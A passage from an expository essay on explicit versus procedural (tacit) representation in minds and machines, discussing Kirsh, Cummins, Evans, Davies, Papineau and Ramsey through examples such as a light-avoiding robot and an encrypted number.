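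The form 2 × 2 × 3 makes it much easier to tell whether the number is divisible by 3. A reader who knows that these are the number's prime factors only has to look for a 3. The reader needs to know that they are prime because 12 is also 2 × 6, where no 3 appears. The list of factors can be long for bigger numbers, but if the notation gives each prime its own place, as in 2² × 3¹, the reader can go straight to the place for 3.

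The encrypted form of 12 is 61, which comes from adding a secret key, 59, one digit at a time and dropping any tens (1 + 5 = 6, and 2 + 9 = 11, which leaves 1). A reader with the key can subtract it the same way, recover 12 and use the digit test. Anyone who takes 61 for an ordinary number will get the wrong answer, because 3 does not divide 61.

If the sender chose the key at random and used it only once, a reader without the key can only guess. The 61 could stand for any number from 00 to 99, and 34 of these hundred are multiples of 3, just as before the message arrived. So the 61 by itself contains no information about divisibility. Most practical ciphers, though, use a short key for long messages, so someone could in principle try every key until a sensible message came out. The information is there, but extracting it would take an enormous amount of computation. Mutual information doesn't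 measure that computation, so it can be almost as high for a good cipher as for plain text.

| What is on the page | Who reads it | What the reader has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | someone who knows the digit test | add the digits, which takes longer for longer numbers |
| 12 | someone who knows the three times table | remember, but only as far as the table goes |
| 2² × 3¹ | someone who knows it lists prime factors | look at the place for 3 |
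| 61 | someone with the key | decrypt it, then use the digit test |
| 61 | someone without the key | nothing that would help |
| 110 (12 in base three) | someone who knows base three | check that the last digit is 0 |

On Kirsh's account, divisibility by 3 is explicit in the factored form and in base three for readers who know the notation. In decimal, it is explicit for people who know their multiplication tables, if the number is small. It isn't explicit for anyone in the encrypted form, although it is close to explicit for a reader with the key.

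Under Dennett's definition, it is less obvious whether "2² × 3¹" explicitly represents the number's divisibility by 3. Divisibility could be implied content, since no token expresses it directly and it follows from the 3 having a positive exponent. But one could also say that, in this notation, a positive exponent on the 3 simply means "divisible by 3". The marks are the same either way, and it is hard to see how to choose between these interpretations without considering what a reader does with the marks, so even the structural definition seems to need a particular reader.

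The best format also depends on the task, because a format that makes one fact easier to extract often makes another harder. To decide whether 2 × 3 × 17 is more than 101, you have to multiply it out, but in decimal you can see immediately that 102 is more than 101.

### Which reader, and how much work?

Neuroscientists have adopted a similar idea. According to *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018), they sometimes call information in a pattern of brain activity "explicit" when a downstream neuron, whose abilities are quite limited, could read it out directly. *Use and usability* (2026) describes the usual limit on this readout as a single plausible stage of further processing.

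For example, take a simplified neuron that receives signals from two cells, A and B, each of which is either on (1) or off (0). It multiplies the signals by weights *a* and *b*, and fires if the total is greater than a threshold *t*. With weights of 1 and a threshold of 1.5, it fires only when both cells are on. But no choice of weights and threshold makes it fire when exactly one of them is on. It would have to stay silent when both are off, so *t* could not be less than 0. It would have to fire for either cell alone, so *a* and *b* would both have to be greater than *t*. But then

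*a* + *b* > 2*t* ≥ *t*,

and it would also fire when both are on. The two cells together carry full information about whether exactly one of them is on, and a small network with an intermediate layer can extract it. For a single neuron of this kind it isn't explicit.

This makes explicitness a matter of degree. You can measure it by how many stages of processing a reader needs. For neural networks, *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) mentions how complex a decoder has to be and how much data it takes to train one. The philosopher Andy Clark, whom Steiner quotes, adds a second dimension, the variety of ways a system can use the information. On this view, a line in the lookup robot's table that only the steering routine could read would be less explicit than one that a route planner could also read.

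People can also struggle to understand notation that is explicit by any ordinary standard. The blogger tsvibt (2023) describes being able to define every term in a mathematical expression but still not really knowing what it means. The reader has not yet connected the definitions with the rest of what they know.

If explicitness is relative to a reader, it matters whether that reader is part of the system. A scientist's decoder may extract information from brain activity that the rest of the brain doesn't use. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites experiments on human vision in which researchers could decode an object's category from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorised the object. Probes trained on neural networks call for the same caution, because information that is explicit for the probe may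 not be explicit for the network.

Some engineers define explicitness by a reader outside the system. *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (2026) calls knowledge explicit only if it is in a medium separate from the agent that produced it, where someone can read and revise it directly. By this definition, everything in a network's weights or activations is implicit. The distinction is sensible if you want to pass knowledge from one AI system to another, but it would also make everything in a human brain implicit, so we can't use it to determine which of the brain's states are explicit for the brain.

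### Does this leave anything of the contrast?

If explicitness depended only on how little processing a system needs to use its information, the wired robot's representation would be more explicit than the lookup robot's. The lookup robot has to fetch and decode a line of its table before it can turn, while the wired robot has nothing to fetch. The wiring would then be the most explicit representation, although it was supposed to be the standard example of an implicit one.

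"Using information" can mean extracting a fact and working with it, or just acting in a way that suits the fact. The wired robot acts in a way that suits dark shelters, but it never extracts the fact that shelter is dark. Kirsh's measure concerns how hard information is to extract, and extraction has to produce something. Chandler says that once a system has extracted information and used it, the system represents it explicitly, however long that took. Before then, the information was only potentially explicit. This fits the encrypted 12, since decryption produces a new token, "12", which the reader can then work with. But we still need something like Dennett's conditions to tell when extraction is complete.

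Steiner reads Kirsh as still requiring a distinct physical vehicle, and the requirement that vehicles be easy to separate suggests the same. You can change the lookup robot's line about shelters without changing its line about chargers, but the wired robot has no part you could change to correct "shelter is dark" without also changing how it steers in general. The wired robot therefore fails Kirsh's first condition, and its speed doesn't make up for that.

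Clark and another philosopher, Hugh Clapin, go further and drop the requirement of a distinct vehicle. They think knowledge stored in overlapping connection weights can be explicit if the system can easily unfold it. Steiner objects that this confuses how a system stores content with how well it can access that content. He also thinks it wrongly excludes states deep in the visual system, which have a definite format and clear effects but which few other processes can use. Finally, he argues that it ignores the difference between information a system could access now and information it is accessing now.

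The second objection is less damaging if explicitness is relative to a reader, because a state deep in the visual system can be explicit for the next stage of vision and for nothing else. The other two seem right, at least about cases like the unit with weights 3 and 2. The unit can produce the answer 5 in one step, so the 5 is accessible, but nothing in the unit has the value 5 before the inputs arrive. To change that answer to 7 and keep the other at 1, you would have to change both weights, to 4 and 3. You can still separate the two contents by calculation, so they are somewhat easier to separate than those in the robot's wires. *Explicitness with psychological ground* takes a position between the two camps, keeping a structural requirement but treating explicitness as continuous.

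Giving the wired robot a switch that crosses its wires would create another intermediate case. The robot would head for the dark with the switch in one position and for the light with it in the other. The switch is a distinct object with two settings, and the circuit responds to it. That is close to an explicit representation of where shelter is, but one could also say that the switch merely selects one of two machines. Dennett used a similar example, an elevator that switches between a weekday program and a program for nights and weekends, and classed it as a temporary kind of tacit representation.

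If a second circuit also depends on the switch, perhaps one that signals to other robots where to hide, and then a third, the switch looks more and more like a line in a table, with no obvious point at which it becomes one. Soldering the switch in place makes it less like one. The robot will behave exactly as before, but nobody can change where it looks for shelter without rebuilding its steering.

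## How a system's workings can carry content

With its switch soldered in place, the wired robot no longer stores a fact about shelter that it could read, but it still acts as if shelter were dark. Defenders of procedural representation think the content remains in the way the robot works. They can appeal to an old argument that no system can store all the information it needs in a form it has to read first.

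### The Tortoise's objection

In 1895 Lewis Carroll published a short dialogue, *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*. Achilles has two premises about a triangle:

- A: Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.

Achilles wants the Tortoise to accept the conclusion, Z, that the two sides are equal to each other. The Tortoise accepts A and B but wants a reason to go from them to Z. Achilles therefore adds a premise, C: if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C too, but wants a reason to go from A, B and C to Z. Achilles adds D: if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Each new premise leaves the same gap, so the Tortoise never draws the conclusion. To draw it, the Tortoise would have to make an inference, not just accept another statement about inferences.

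In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle used an argument with the same structure against the view that people act intelligently only if they first consult a proposition about how to act. Consulting a proposition is itself something people do well or badly. A cook might pick the wrong recipe or misapply the right one. If consulting a recipe intelligently required consulting another proposition first, the cook would never get started. Piccinini and Hetherington, in *Knowing That as Knowing How*, discuss this view as "intellectualism", which explains knowing how to do something in terms of knowing that something is the case.

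For a machine, the argument goes like this:

1. Suppose that a system can perform an operation only by reading a stored rule for it.
2. Reading and applying a rule is an operation too.
3. So the system needs another rule before it can apply that one, and another before it can apply the new one, without end.
4. The system therefore never performs any operation.

Since machines do work, the supposition must be false. A master rule that covered its own use wouldn't help, because the system would have to apply the rule before it could apply it.

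The argument proves that any system must perform some operations without reading rules for them, but it doesn't establish which operations or how many. The system might still contain a description of such an operation, say in an engineer's manual saved to its memory, as long as it can perform the operation without reading the manual.

The regress shows only that the lookup robot fetches a line from its table without reading instructions. It doesn't prove that fetching the line takes knowledge of any kind, or that these basic operations represent anything. A rubber band also stretches without reading a rule for stretching, and nobody concludes that it has tacit knowledge of elasticity. It is more tempting to conclude that the robot has tacit knowledge, because it seems that it must know how to fetch a line and it can't have read how. But this assumes that fetching a line takes knowledge.

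People who accept the argument can therefore still disagree about representation. Ryle was suspicious of explaining skills by inner representations, while Dennett cited Ryle in support of tacit representation. Piccinini and Hetherington reject intellectualism but think brains are full of representations. They hold that knowing a fact is a kind of know-how, which includes knowing how to represent the fact and how to use that representation to guide action.

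Spitzer tries to get from basic operations to representation more directly, arguing that any intelligent system must obtain and use information about its environment, and that anything that conveys information is a representation of some sort. One test case is the female cricket, which finds a male by his song. Her tracheal tube is specially built to transmit songs at her species' frequency, and each burst of song triggers a turn and some movement toward him. Andy Clark sees nothing here worth calling an internal representation, but Spitzer's argument implies there is one.

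Even if we accept Spitzer's premises, the argument works better for passing states of the world than for lasting regularities. The sound in the cricket's tube conveys where the male is now. The tube is also tuned to the frequency at which males of her species sing, but because this tuning never changes during her life, it isn't obvious that it conveys this fact about males to any part of her.

### Where the queen rule might be

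Cummins starts from Dennett's chess program, which seemed to think it should get its queen out early, although nothing in it had that content. He first sets aside a case he finds boring, in which the program has a rule to form the goal of deploying its highest-rated piece whenever some condition holds. If the condition usually holds early in the game, when that piece is the queen, the running system will form the explicit goal "deploy the queen". Someone who searched only the program's text would miss this goal.

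In the interesting cases, the system never forms such a goal. The information may then be in the order of the system's steps. Cummins calls this *control-implicit* information. He imagines a system that diagnoses faults in circuits and checks the capacitors only after confirming that the power supply works. While it checks the capacitors, it has the information that the power supply works, although it hasn't recorded this anywhere.

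Similarly, a chess program might consider its pieces from the lowest rated to the highest, moving on only if it finds no acceptable move. Suppose its designer had the middle game in mind and made it favour aggressive moves. Few early moves are aggressive, so the program soon rejects all the moves with lesser pieces and reaches the queen. At that point it is in effect operating on the assumption that no lesser piece has an acceptable move.

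Control-implicit information is closer to an explicit representation than it may seem, because an ordinary computer keeps its place in a program with a counter, a physical state that changes as the checks proceed. But what we can infer from the counter about the power supply depends on the order of the instructions. If a programmer swaps the two checks, the system can be checking capacitors without having tested the power supply.

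Information can also be partly in the environment, which Cummins calls *domain-implicit*. His example is a set of directions to his house: "Two lefts, a right, opposite the blue Chevy station wagon." The directions don't include the house's location, and you can't work it out without following them, either on the street or on a map. Nor could you tell just from directions like these to two people's homes whether they led to the same address. Yet if you end up at the bus depot, you can complain that Cummins gave you the wrong information.

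A chess program's early queen moves could arise in the same way. The program might use weak tactics for controlling the centre, and good opponents might exploit them until only the queen can protect its knights. Cummins remarks that bringing the queen out early is then really the opponent's goal.

The wired robot has two contents to classify. The first is a rule about light. The wiring makes the robot turn away from the brighter side, wherever it is. The second is "shelter is dark". Nothing in the wiring concerns shelter, and turning away from light leads the robot to shelter only because of how the tray is arranged. This second content is therefore domain-implicit at best, like the address of Cummins's house.

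### Procedures and facts in early AI

Cummins's remaining kind of inexplicit information comes from rules that a system executes but doesn't store as information for itself. AI researchers had already debated a similar question in the 1970s, namely whether to give a program its knowledge as procedures or as declarative statements.

A declarative statement can have many uses. Terry Winograd, who reviewed the dispute in 1975, saw this as an advantage because a programmer needs to enter a fact only once. For example, a robot could use "shelter is dark" both to find shelter and to infer that a bright box isn't shelter. A procedure for finding shelter serves only the first purpose, but the robot can follow it without working out how to use the fact.

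According to Cummins, everyone eventually decided that the choice depended on what was convenient for the programmer. In 1976 the AI researcher Drew McDermott told colleagues never to talk about the matter again. Cummins ignored this advice because he thought the two forms often contained different knowledge.

Cummins compares an expert at repairing appliances with a novice. The expert has a rule: if the appliance doesn't start, find out if it is plugged in. The novice has only a belief, that an appliance won't start if it isn't plugged in, and has to infer from this that the plug is worth checking. Cummins expects the novice to be slower and to make different sorts of errors. The novice's belief also has uses that the expert's rule lacks. Someone who wants to stop a child from starting the blender can use it to infer that unplugging the blender will work.

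A repair program could store the expert's rule in memory and look it up, or it could simply execute the rule, as CHESS does with its queen rule. Cummins notes that the rules have to be in memory if we want the system to change them. So "procedural" can mean that a content concerns what to do, or that it has no separate vehicle, and a rule in memory is procedural only in the first sense. Piccinini and Hetherington complain of a related confusion in neuroscience, where "explicit" often just means "declarative" and "implicit" means "procedural". They define an explicit representation as one that the agent can put into words with little computation.

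Cummins grants that a system that executes a rule contains information because of its physical structure. He even grants that cognitive science mostly explains behaviour by such rules. But he says little about how to tell which rule a system is executing. If two sets of instructions always produce the same behaviour, it isn't clear what it would mean for a system to contain one and not the other.

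### A hundred axioms or twenty-one

The philosopher W. V. Quine had raised this problem for grammar. Linguists could write different sets of rules that fit everything a speaker says, and Quine doubted that there was any fact about which set guided the speaker. Gareth Evans replied in *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981), using a very small language as an example.

The language has ten names and ten predicates, and each sentence joins one name to one predicate, so there are 10 × 10 = 100 sentences. Say that "Ann" is one of the names and "sings" is one of the predicates. We could write a theory of what the sentences mean with 100 axioms, one for each sentence. One of the axioms would be:

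"Ann sings" is true if and only if Ann sings.

We could instead write a theory with 21 axioms. Ten each give the reference of one name, for instance that "Ann" refers to Ann. Another ten each give the meaning of one predicate, for instance that "sings" applies to whatever sings. The last is a rule of composition, that a sentence is true if and only if its predicate applies to whatever its name refers to. This rule and the axioms for "Ann" and "sings" together imply that "Ann sings" is true if and only if Ann sings. We can derive the truth conditions of the other 99 sentences in the same way.

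Both theories give the same results, so we can't tell which one describes a speaker by checking whether the speaker understands all the sentences. Evans proposed looking at how the speaker comes to understand them and what happens when that understanding breaks down.

| What happens | Speaker with 100 separate entries | Speaker with 21 entries |
|---|---|---|
| learns a new name from one sentence | understands that sentence | understands all ten sentences with that name |
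| loses one entry | stops understanding one sentence | stops understanding ten sentences, or all 100 if it is the composition rule |
| discovers that "sings" really means "whistles" | has to correct ten entries | has to correct one |

These patterns can be strong evidence. Suppose that after a stroke someone no longer understands ten sentences, and that these are exactly the ten that contain "Ann". If the speaker had 100 separate entries and the stroke destroyed ten of them at random, there would be

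100! / (10! × 90!) ≈ 17.3 trillion

equally likely sets of ten. Only 20 of these sets consist of all the sentences with a particular name or predicate, so the chance of losing any such set is about one in 870 billion.

But strokes don't destroy entries at random, so the pattern of loss can mislead. Imagine a brain that holds the 100 entries in a grid, with a row for each name and a column for each predicate. Damage along one row would remove all the "Ann" sentences together, as if the speaker had lost a single entry for "Ann". The speaker would still have to learn a new name one sentence at a time, which would show that the entries are separate, so it is safer to use several kinds of evidence. All these patterns are only evidence of how the speaker is organised inside, which is what we want to find out.

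Martin Davies made this explicit in *Tacit Knowledge and Semantic Theory* (1987) with a test of causal structure. If a theory uses the same axiom to derive the meanings of two sentences, the speaker's understanding of both must depend on the same cause. For example, a single state must help explain why the speaker understands "Ann sings", "Ann sleeps" and the other sentences about Ann. That state must also be specific to those sentences. Understanding them depends on a supply of oxygen to the brain, but so does understanding every other sentence, so the oxygen isn't what the speaker knows about "Ann".

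The test can separate theories that look almost the same. For instance, we could build the composition rule into each predicate's axiom, so that the axiom for "sings" covers any sentence that joins a name to "sings", leaving 20 axioms instead of 21. A speaker with 21 separate states could lose the ability to combine words while each word's own state remained intact, but a speaker with 20 couldn't, because no separate state handles combination.

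Davies doesn't require the speaker to have an axiom written inside them. This avoids one of the objections that Kirsh (1983) makes to the linguist Noam Chomsky in *Representation and Rationality*. On Kirsh's reading, Chomsky matched a speaker's knowledge of a grammatical rule, such as the one for turning active sentences into passive ones, to a rule in an inner language of the brain. But Kirsh also thought it pointless to hope for a neat match between what a system knows and the states that make it work. If so, real speakers may fail Davies's test for every tidy theory, or pass only roughly.

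The wired robot passes the test for representing a simple rule. It turns right whenever the light is stronger on the left, however large the difference, and all these turns depend on the same wire. A robot with a separate circuit for each level of brightness might behave the same way, but it would fail the test because its turns wouldn't have a common cause. The same distinction could be useful for artificial neural networks, whose weights don't show at a glance whether similar answers have a common cause.

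But a rubber band also passes the test, because its elasticity explains how it responds to every pull. We can use the test to find out which generalisation a system's structure embodies, but not whether the system represents that generalisation. In the cases Davies discusses, the structure connects states that already have contents, such as hearing a particular sentence and taking it to mean something. A pull on a rubber band isn't about anything, so the band can pass the test without representing anything.

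Evans also denied that the speaker's state is a belief. He compared a rat that avoids a poisonous food with a person who believes the food is poisonous. The rat's state only stops it from eating the food. The person can use the belief to warn a friend or murder an enemy, depending on what else they believe and want. A speaker's state concerning "Ann" is more like the rat's, since it helps the speaker understand sentences and does little else.

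### Papineau's ladder

Many ways of getting around in the world fall between the rubber band and the poisoner in complexity. In *The Evolution of Means-End Reasoning* (2001), David Papineau arranged some of them as a ladder of increasingly complex organisms, with each rung adding something to the one before.

| Organism | How it behaves | For example |
|---|---|---|
| Monotomata | always does the same thing | keeps opening and closing its mouth |
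| Opportunists | act when a condition holds | open their mouths when food touches them |
| Needers | act when a condition holds and they have a need | do this only when hungry |
| Choosers | have several needs and act on the strongest | stop eating and flee from a predator |
| Learners | do the same, with links that experience has shaped | press a lever because this has produced food |

The wired robot responds to where the light is whether or not it needs shelter, because it has no internal state that registers that need. In systems like this, it is hard to separate information from instructions. Camp and Shupe (2017), in *Instrumental Reasoning in Nonhuman Animals*, mention the idea that simple creatures have mixed states such as "food-to-eat" and "predator-to-avoid", where a person would have a separate belief and desire.

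In *Human Minds*, Papineau ties the representation of general facts to needs. He considers an animal that does B in condition C when it has a drive for some outcome O, such as food. If the animal has this disposition because its ancestors got O by doing B in C, Papineau holds that the drive represents O and the disposition represents the causal fact that doing B in C will produce O. One attraction of requiring a drive is that it helps settle which outcome the content concerns. When an animal opens its mouth, this has many effects, including using up energy, but if hunger triggers the behaviour, getting food is the natural candidate.

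Papineau anticipates the objection that this fact is at best represented procedurally, and gives two replies. One is that a disposition must have a physical basis, since something physical distinguishes the animals that have it from those that don't. This is true, but it doesn't show that the disposition represents anything, since a rubber band's elasticity also has a physical basis.

Papineau also replies that the basis of the disposition takes part in a simple piece of practical reasoning. The animal wants O and perceives C, and these states combine with the disposition to lead it to do B. The sentence "B in C produces O" would have the same effect, so Papineau sees no reason to treat the disposition differently.

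Carroll's dialogue suggests a reason. In a single inference, you can always replace a premise with a rule. Someone who accepts "if it is raining, the road is wet" can infer that the road is wet when it rains, but so can someone who has no such premise and simply passes from "it is raining" to "the road is wet". Only the person with the premise can also use it for other inferences, such as concluding from a dry road that it isn't raining. The animal's disposition works like a rule, taking a drive and a perception and producing behaviour.

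Papineau gives the example of a primate that shakes apple trees when it is hungry and throws apples at predators when they threaten it. It has the information that shaking trees produces apples and that throwing apples repels predators, but it can't combine the two. If a predator comes when there are no apples within reach, the primate won't shake a tree to get some, because only hunger makes it do that.

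Learning by reward doesn't remove this limit, because it changes where a disposition comes from but not how it works. If the primate had learned both habits from its own successes, they would still be two separate dispositions, and it would have to produce the new combination by chance before a reward could reinforce it. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Towers and Trees*, describes Dennett's broader claim that all adaptive improvement depends on trial and error, both in evolution and within an animal's lifetime.

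Papineau found that classical conditioning is enough for an animal to produce novel behaviour by combining information, an ability he had first hoped was unique to people. A hungry dog is disposed to approach food. If it learns that a bell comes before food, it will approach when it hears the bell, even though neither it nor any of its ancestors has ever gained anything by approaching a bell alone. In Papineau's terms, the dog has combined "bells are followed by food" with "approaching food leads to eating". The brittle stars that learned to come out in the dark might have combined information about darkness and shrimp in a similar way.

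The dog doesn't need a separate representation of either fact, though. The bell activates the state that food normally activates, and that state triggers the usual responses to food. The two dispositions combine because the first ends in the state that starts the second. Shaking a tree produces apples in the world, but nothing inside the primate leads from the predator to shaking the tree.

Rats are a harder case. In experiments that Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson reported in 1990, hungry rats learned that a bar produced dry food pellets and a lever produced sugar solution. When the rats were later thirsty, they pressed the lever only if they had already found that the solution relieved thirst better than the pellets did. They seem to have combined the fact that the lever produces the solution with the fact that the solution relieves thirst. But the earlier experience may instead have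 given them a new need for the solution itself, which then triggered lever-pressing directly.

Impressive behaviour doesn't settle the matter either. Camp and Shupe describe a rhesus monkey, 84J, that opens coconuts by carrying them to a concrete dock and tossing them in a particular way. No other monkey in its troop of about 1,000 can do this. It may have worked out that a hard, flat surface would crack the shell, or it may have found the method by luck and repeated it.

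Papineau gives his own plan for a haircut as a clear case of combining general facts. The barber down the road will want to talk about philosophy, so he should go to the one in Camden Town. The tube will be crowded, but it's a nice day and the walk takes only twenty minutes, so he should put on suitable shoes and have breakfast now. He may never have carried out this sequence of steps before. He could also use each fact in a different plan. If he wanted to talk about philosophy, for example, he could use what he knows about the local barber to decide to go there instead.

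General information becomes explicit when an organism can combine separate general facts to infer what to do, without each new combination having to be wired in or learned by reward. None of the five rungs requires this, not even those where organisms learn. Which real animals can do it is an open question. The distinction is also less sharp than the ladder makes it look, because an animal might be able to combine facts about food but not about predators.

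### The strongest version

Davies's test identifies the generalisation that a structure embodies, and Papineau's conditions give a reason to call it content. Together they support a fairly strong version of procedural representation. A system procedurally represents that doing B in condition C brings about O if:

- one structure in the system is the cause of a range of responses that fit this generalisation, so that damaging or changing the structure affects all of them;
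- this structure acts on states that have contents of their own, including a perception that C holds and a need for O;
- the system has the structure because doing B in C brought about O in its own past or its ancestors' past, or because a designer expected it to;
- the system has no separate vehicle for the generalisation that it could read or combine with other facts.

The history requirement makes error possible. If the world changes and B no longer brings about O, the content is false, and its falsity helps explain why the system fails. The requirement that the structure act on contentful states excludes the rubber band. The history requirement alone would not exclude it, because a manufacturer made the band elastic for the usefulness of stretching. William Ramsey would object that this account only describes a mechanism suited to its surroundings, and that calling the mechanism a representation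 explains nothing more.

The wired robot doesn't meet all four conditions, because it has no state that registers a need for shelter. Suppose an engineer adds a damp sensor that connects the motors only when rain is coming, so that the robot seeks shelter when it needs to stay dry. If we accept that its signals have contents, the new robot meets all four conditions. It represents that turning away from the brighter side leads to shelter, but it still doesn't represent that shelter is dark, because it has no state for shelter that it could connect with darkness in any other way.

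## Arguments that procedural cases are not representation

A sceptic could accept every fact about the robot with the damp sensor and still refuse to say it represents anything. If its circuit and the engineer's reasons for installing it already explain what the robot does, it isn't clear what we gain by adding that the circuit has content.

### Pumps, sponges and representations

The philosopher William Ramsey argues that we gain nothing by calling such cases representation. His book *Representation Reconsidered* (2007) compares inner representations to the celestial spheres of ancient astronomy. In Ptolemy's system the stars circled the Earth every day, and a solid sphere explained why they kept their places relative to each other. Copernicus had the Earth turn instead, so the stars no longer needed anything to hold them, but he kept the sphere. Ramsey thinks cognitive scientists have kept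 representations in much the same way. Representations explained something when theorists saw the mind as a computer that manipulates symbols, but researchers then carried them over into theories of neural networks, where they mostly explain nothing.

His argument against procedural representation, which he calls "tacit", goes roughly like this:

1. A representation has to do a job that we can recognise as representing, and its content has to matter to how it does that job.
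2. All that a built-in disposition does is cause certain behaviour in certain conditions.
3. Causing behaviour in certain conditions is not recognisably the job of representing.
4. So a built-in disposition is not a representation.

He adds that if we called such dispositions representations anyway, practically every mechanism would be one.

Ramsey defends the first premise in the book's opening chapter, *Demands on a representational theory*. Suppose a biologist claims that some structure in the body is a pump but, when we ask how it pumps, says only that it absorbs a chemical. Pumps move things from one place to another, so the biologist has described a sponge. Similarly, someone who claims to have found a representation should be able to say what it does that makes it one.

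Scientists might reply that they can define a technical term however they like. A commenter on the blog post *Ramsey Reconsiders Representation* makes a similar objection, that neuroscientists use "representation" to mean roughly that one thing indicates another. In his book, Ramsey answers by imagining a theory on which most diseases are caused by "representations" that turn out to be ordinary viruses and bacteria. The theory might explain illness very well, but the explanation would come entirely from facts about viruses and bacteria. Calling them representations would only raise false expectations, such as that people fall ill because something inside them is untrue.

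Ramsey also doesn't think a neat definition would settle the matter. The AI pioneer Allen Newell proposed that X designates Y for a process if the process takes X as input and its behaviour then depends on Y. Ramsey points out that his digestion takes in cold beer, and what it does next often depends on what else he has eaten. By Newell's definition, the beer would designate his earlier meal. Ramsey therefore relies on our ordinary sense of what representations do, and admits that this requires a judgment call.

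A compass illustrates what Ramsey calls the job description challenge. Its needle has content because its position depends on magnetic north, but it works as a representation because it informs someone, such as a hiker, about directions. You could understand the magnetism without knowing that anyone used it this way. Nobody inside a brain reads its states as a hiker reads a compass, so a theory of inner representation has to explain what takes the hiker's place, without bringing in another mind and without reducing the representation to a link in a causal chain.

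The consumer, the part of a system that uses a representation, was supposed to replace the hiker. Ramsey complains that Millikan never makes clear what consuming a representation involves inside a system, and even seems to treat the flow of adrenalin in a threatening situation as nearly representational. The same worry applies to the wired robot's motors. If a motor counts as a consumer just because it speeds up when more current arrives, then so does a light bulb, because it brightens when its dimmer lets more current through.

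Ramsey does accept that some inner states are representations. One kind is a *structural representation*, whose parts are related to each other in the same way as the parts of what it represents, as in a map. *Metaphor and Truth* (Tonneau 2011) describes Ramsey's view of a rat that uses such a structure to find its way through a maze. On this view, the rat succeeds because the structure matches the maze, so what the structure stands for is part of the explanation. A second kind occurs inside calculations. If a machine works out 23 × 57 by adding 1150 and 161, we can see it as multiplying only if we take the states it passes between its parts to stand for numbers.

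### Vases, copiers and firing pins

The chapter *Tacit representation and its problems* argues that procedural representation fails the challenge. According to Tonneau, if such cases did qualify, copy machines, for example, would know how to collate papers, and vases would represent the fact that they break if hit hard enough.

Grush (2008), in a review also called *Representation Reconsidered*, explains that this objection mirrors Ramsey's objection to treating reliable responses as representations. Neuroscientists often say that a cell represents edges because edges reliably cause it to fire. Ramsey replies that a gun's firing pin also responds reliably to the trigger, and gunmakers put it there for that reason, but it doesn't represent the trigger. Claims of procedural representation instead rely on something reliably causing certain *effects*. Ramsey thinks this is no better, because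 dispositions are everywhere and calling them dispositions explains as much as calling them representations.

A defender of procedural representation can reply that not every disposition counts as representation. The Evans and Davies test requires a single cause behind a range of responses, and the fuller account also requires states with contents for that cause to act on and a history of success.

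| Mechanism | One cause behind the whole range of responses? | Acts on states with contents? | There because it worked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a vase that breaks when hit | yes | no | no |
| a gun's firing pin | yes | no | yes |
| a copier that collates pages | yes | perhaps | yes |
| the robot with the damp sensor | yes | perhaps | yes |

The demand for a single cause limits *which* rule we can attribute to a mechanism, but it excludes nothing in the table. If a copier had separate circuits for ten-page and twenty-page documents, it wouldn't embody a general rule for collating. The other demands exclude the vase and the firing pin. The copier is in the same position as the robot, since it has a sensor that detects paper, a stored request for ten sets and a designer who wanted them in order. If the robot's signals have contents, it is hard to see why the copier's don't.

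So the reply answers the complaint that every mechanism would count as a representation, because most mechanisms would not meet these conditions, although some office equipment might. It doesn't answer the third premise, because a disposition could meet all the conditions and still do nothing that resembles representing.

For example, if someone moves the boxes to the bright end of the tray, the robot will roll away from the lamp when rain comes and get wet. A defender of procedural representation can say that the robot's circuit represents turning away from the light as leading to shelter, and that this is now false. Ramsey can say that the circuit turns the robot away from the light, that the engineer installed it because the shelters were dark, and that they no longer are. The second explanation seems to leave nothing out, just as we can explain why an old key stops working after a locksmith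 changes the lock without supposing that the key is mistaken about the lock.

Evans's imagined speaker is a harder case for Ramsey. When the speaker loses the ability to understand ten sentences, we can't even describe what those sentences have in common without mentioning "Ann". This is a reason to attribute contents to the states that the speaker's disposition connects, but attributing content to the disposition itself is a further step.

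Sprevak (2011), in *Review of Representation Reconsidered*, accepts more of neuroscience's claims about representation than Ramsey does. Sprevak argues that a cell that detects edges is more than a relay because it belongs to a wider inner model of the world. Its activity stands in for an edge, which helps explain why the animal deals successfully with real edges. This is a good reason to treat some detectors differently from simple relays such as firing pins. The argument is less useful for wiring, because an unchanging connection can't stand in for something the way a cell's activity does.

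Other reviewers disagree about where Ramsey's argument leads. Tonneau thinks Ramsey should have gone further, because by Ramsey's own analysis even inner maps are doubtful. Grush objects that Ramsey moves too quickly from claims about kinds of representation to claims about kinds of system. A neural network might contain map-like models, and a brain might perform some tasks with representations and others without them. If so, we have to look in each case for a structure that functions as a representation, instead of deciding the question for all neural networks at once.

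### Robots without a model of the world

The roboticist Rodney Brooks tried to build robots that worked without representations. His robots wandered around, avoided obstacles and followed corridors. According to Kirsh's *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?* (1991), each robot consisted of many small circuits that ran in parallel. Each circuit took a tiny sample of the available signals, perhaps 10 or 20 bits, and no part of the robot combined these samples into a picture of its surroundings.

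Kirsh shows how this could produce sensible behaviour by imagining an insect that eats sugar and has slow but wily predators. One circuit makes it wander, another makes it feed when it senses sugar, and another makes it run when a predator comes too close. If something looms directly ahead, a fourth circuit overrides the others and makes it stop short. The designer has already set the insect's priorities by deciding which signals override which, so the insect doesn't weigh its goals and choose between them, though an observer might think it does. It also doesn't have to remember where things are, because it can look again.

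Brooks believed that people carry out 97 percent of their activity without concepts. Kirsh accepts that a surprising amount might work this way. Someone assembling a jigsaw puzzle, for example, mostly needs to know where to look and can then see which pieces fit. But Kirsh doubts that thought is as rare or as slow as Brooks suggests. People choose between dozens of words within a few hundred milliseconds whenever they compose a sentence, and they surely use concepts to do it.

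Kirsh remarks that Brooks's robots, which supposedly lack representations, are full of wires whose signals vary with things outside, such as the edge of an object. If that is enough for representation, the robots have many representations. Kirsh concludes that Brooks must be rejecting *symbolic* representations, which a system can combine in new ways. Someone with the concept red can apply it to apples and to paint, and can wonder whether some other object is red. A state that registers an edge for one stage of vision can't be used in thoughts like these, though it may still represent the edge.

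Kirsh also separates what a robot contains from what its designer has to know. The imaginary insect's designer knows that avoiding a collision matters more than finishing a meal. The insect follows this priority because one signal overrides another, and no part of it stores the priority as a statement. So we can build such a creature without giving it an explicit representation of its priorities. But building one wouldn't settle whether the override represents them procedurally, because both sides would expect the robot to work.

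### The arms of a steam engine

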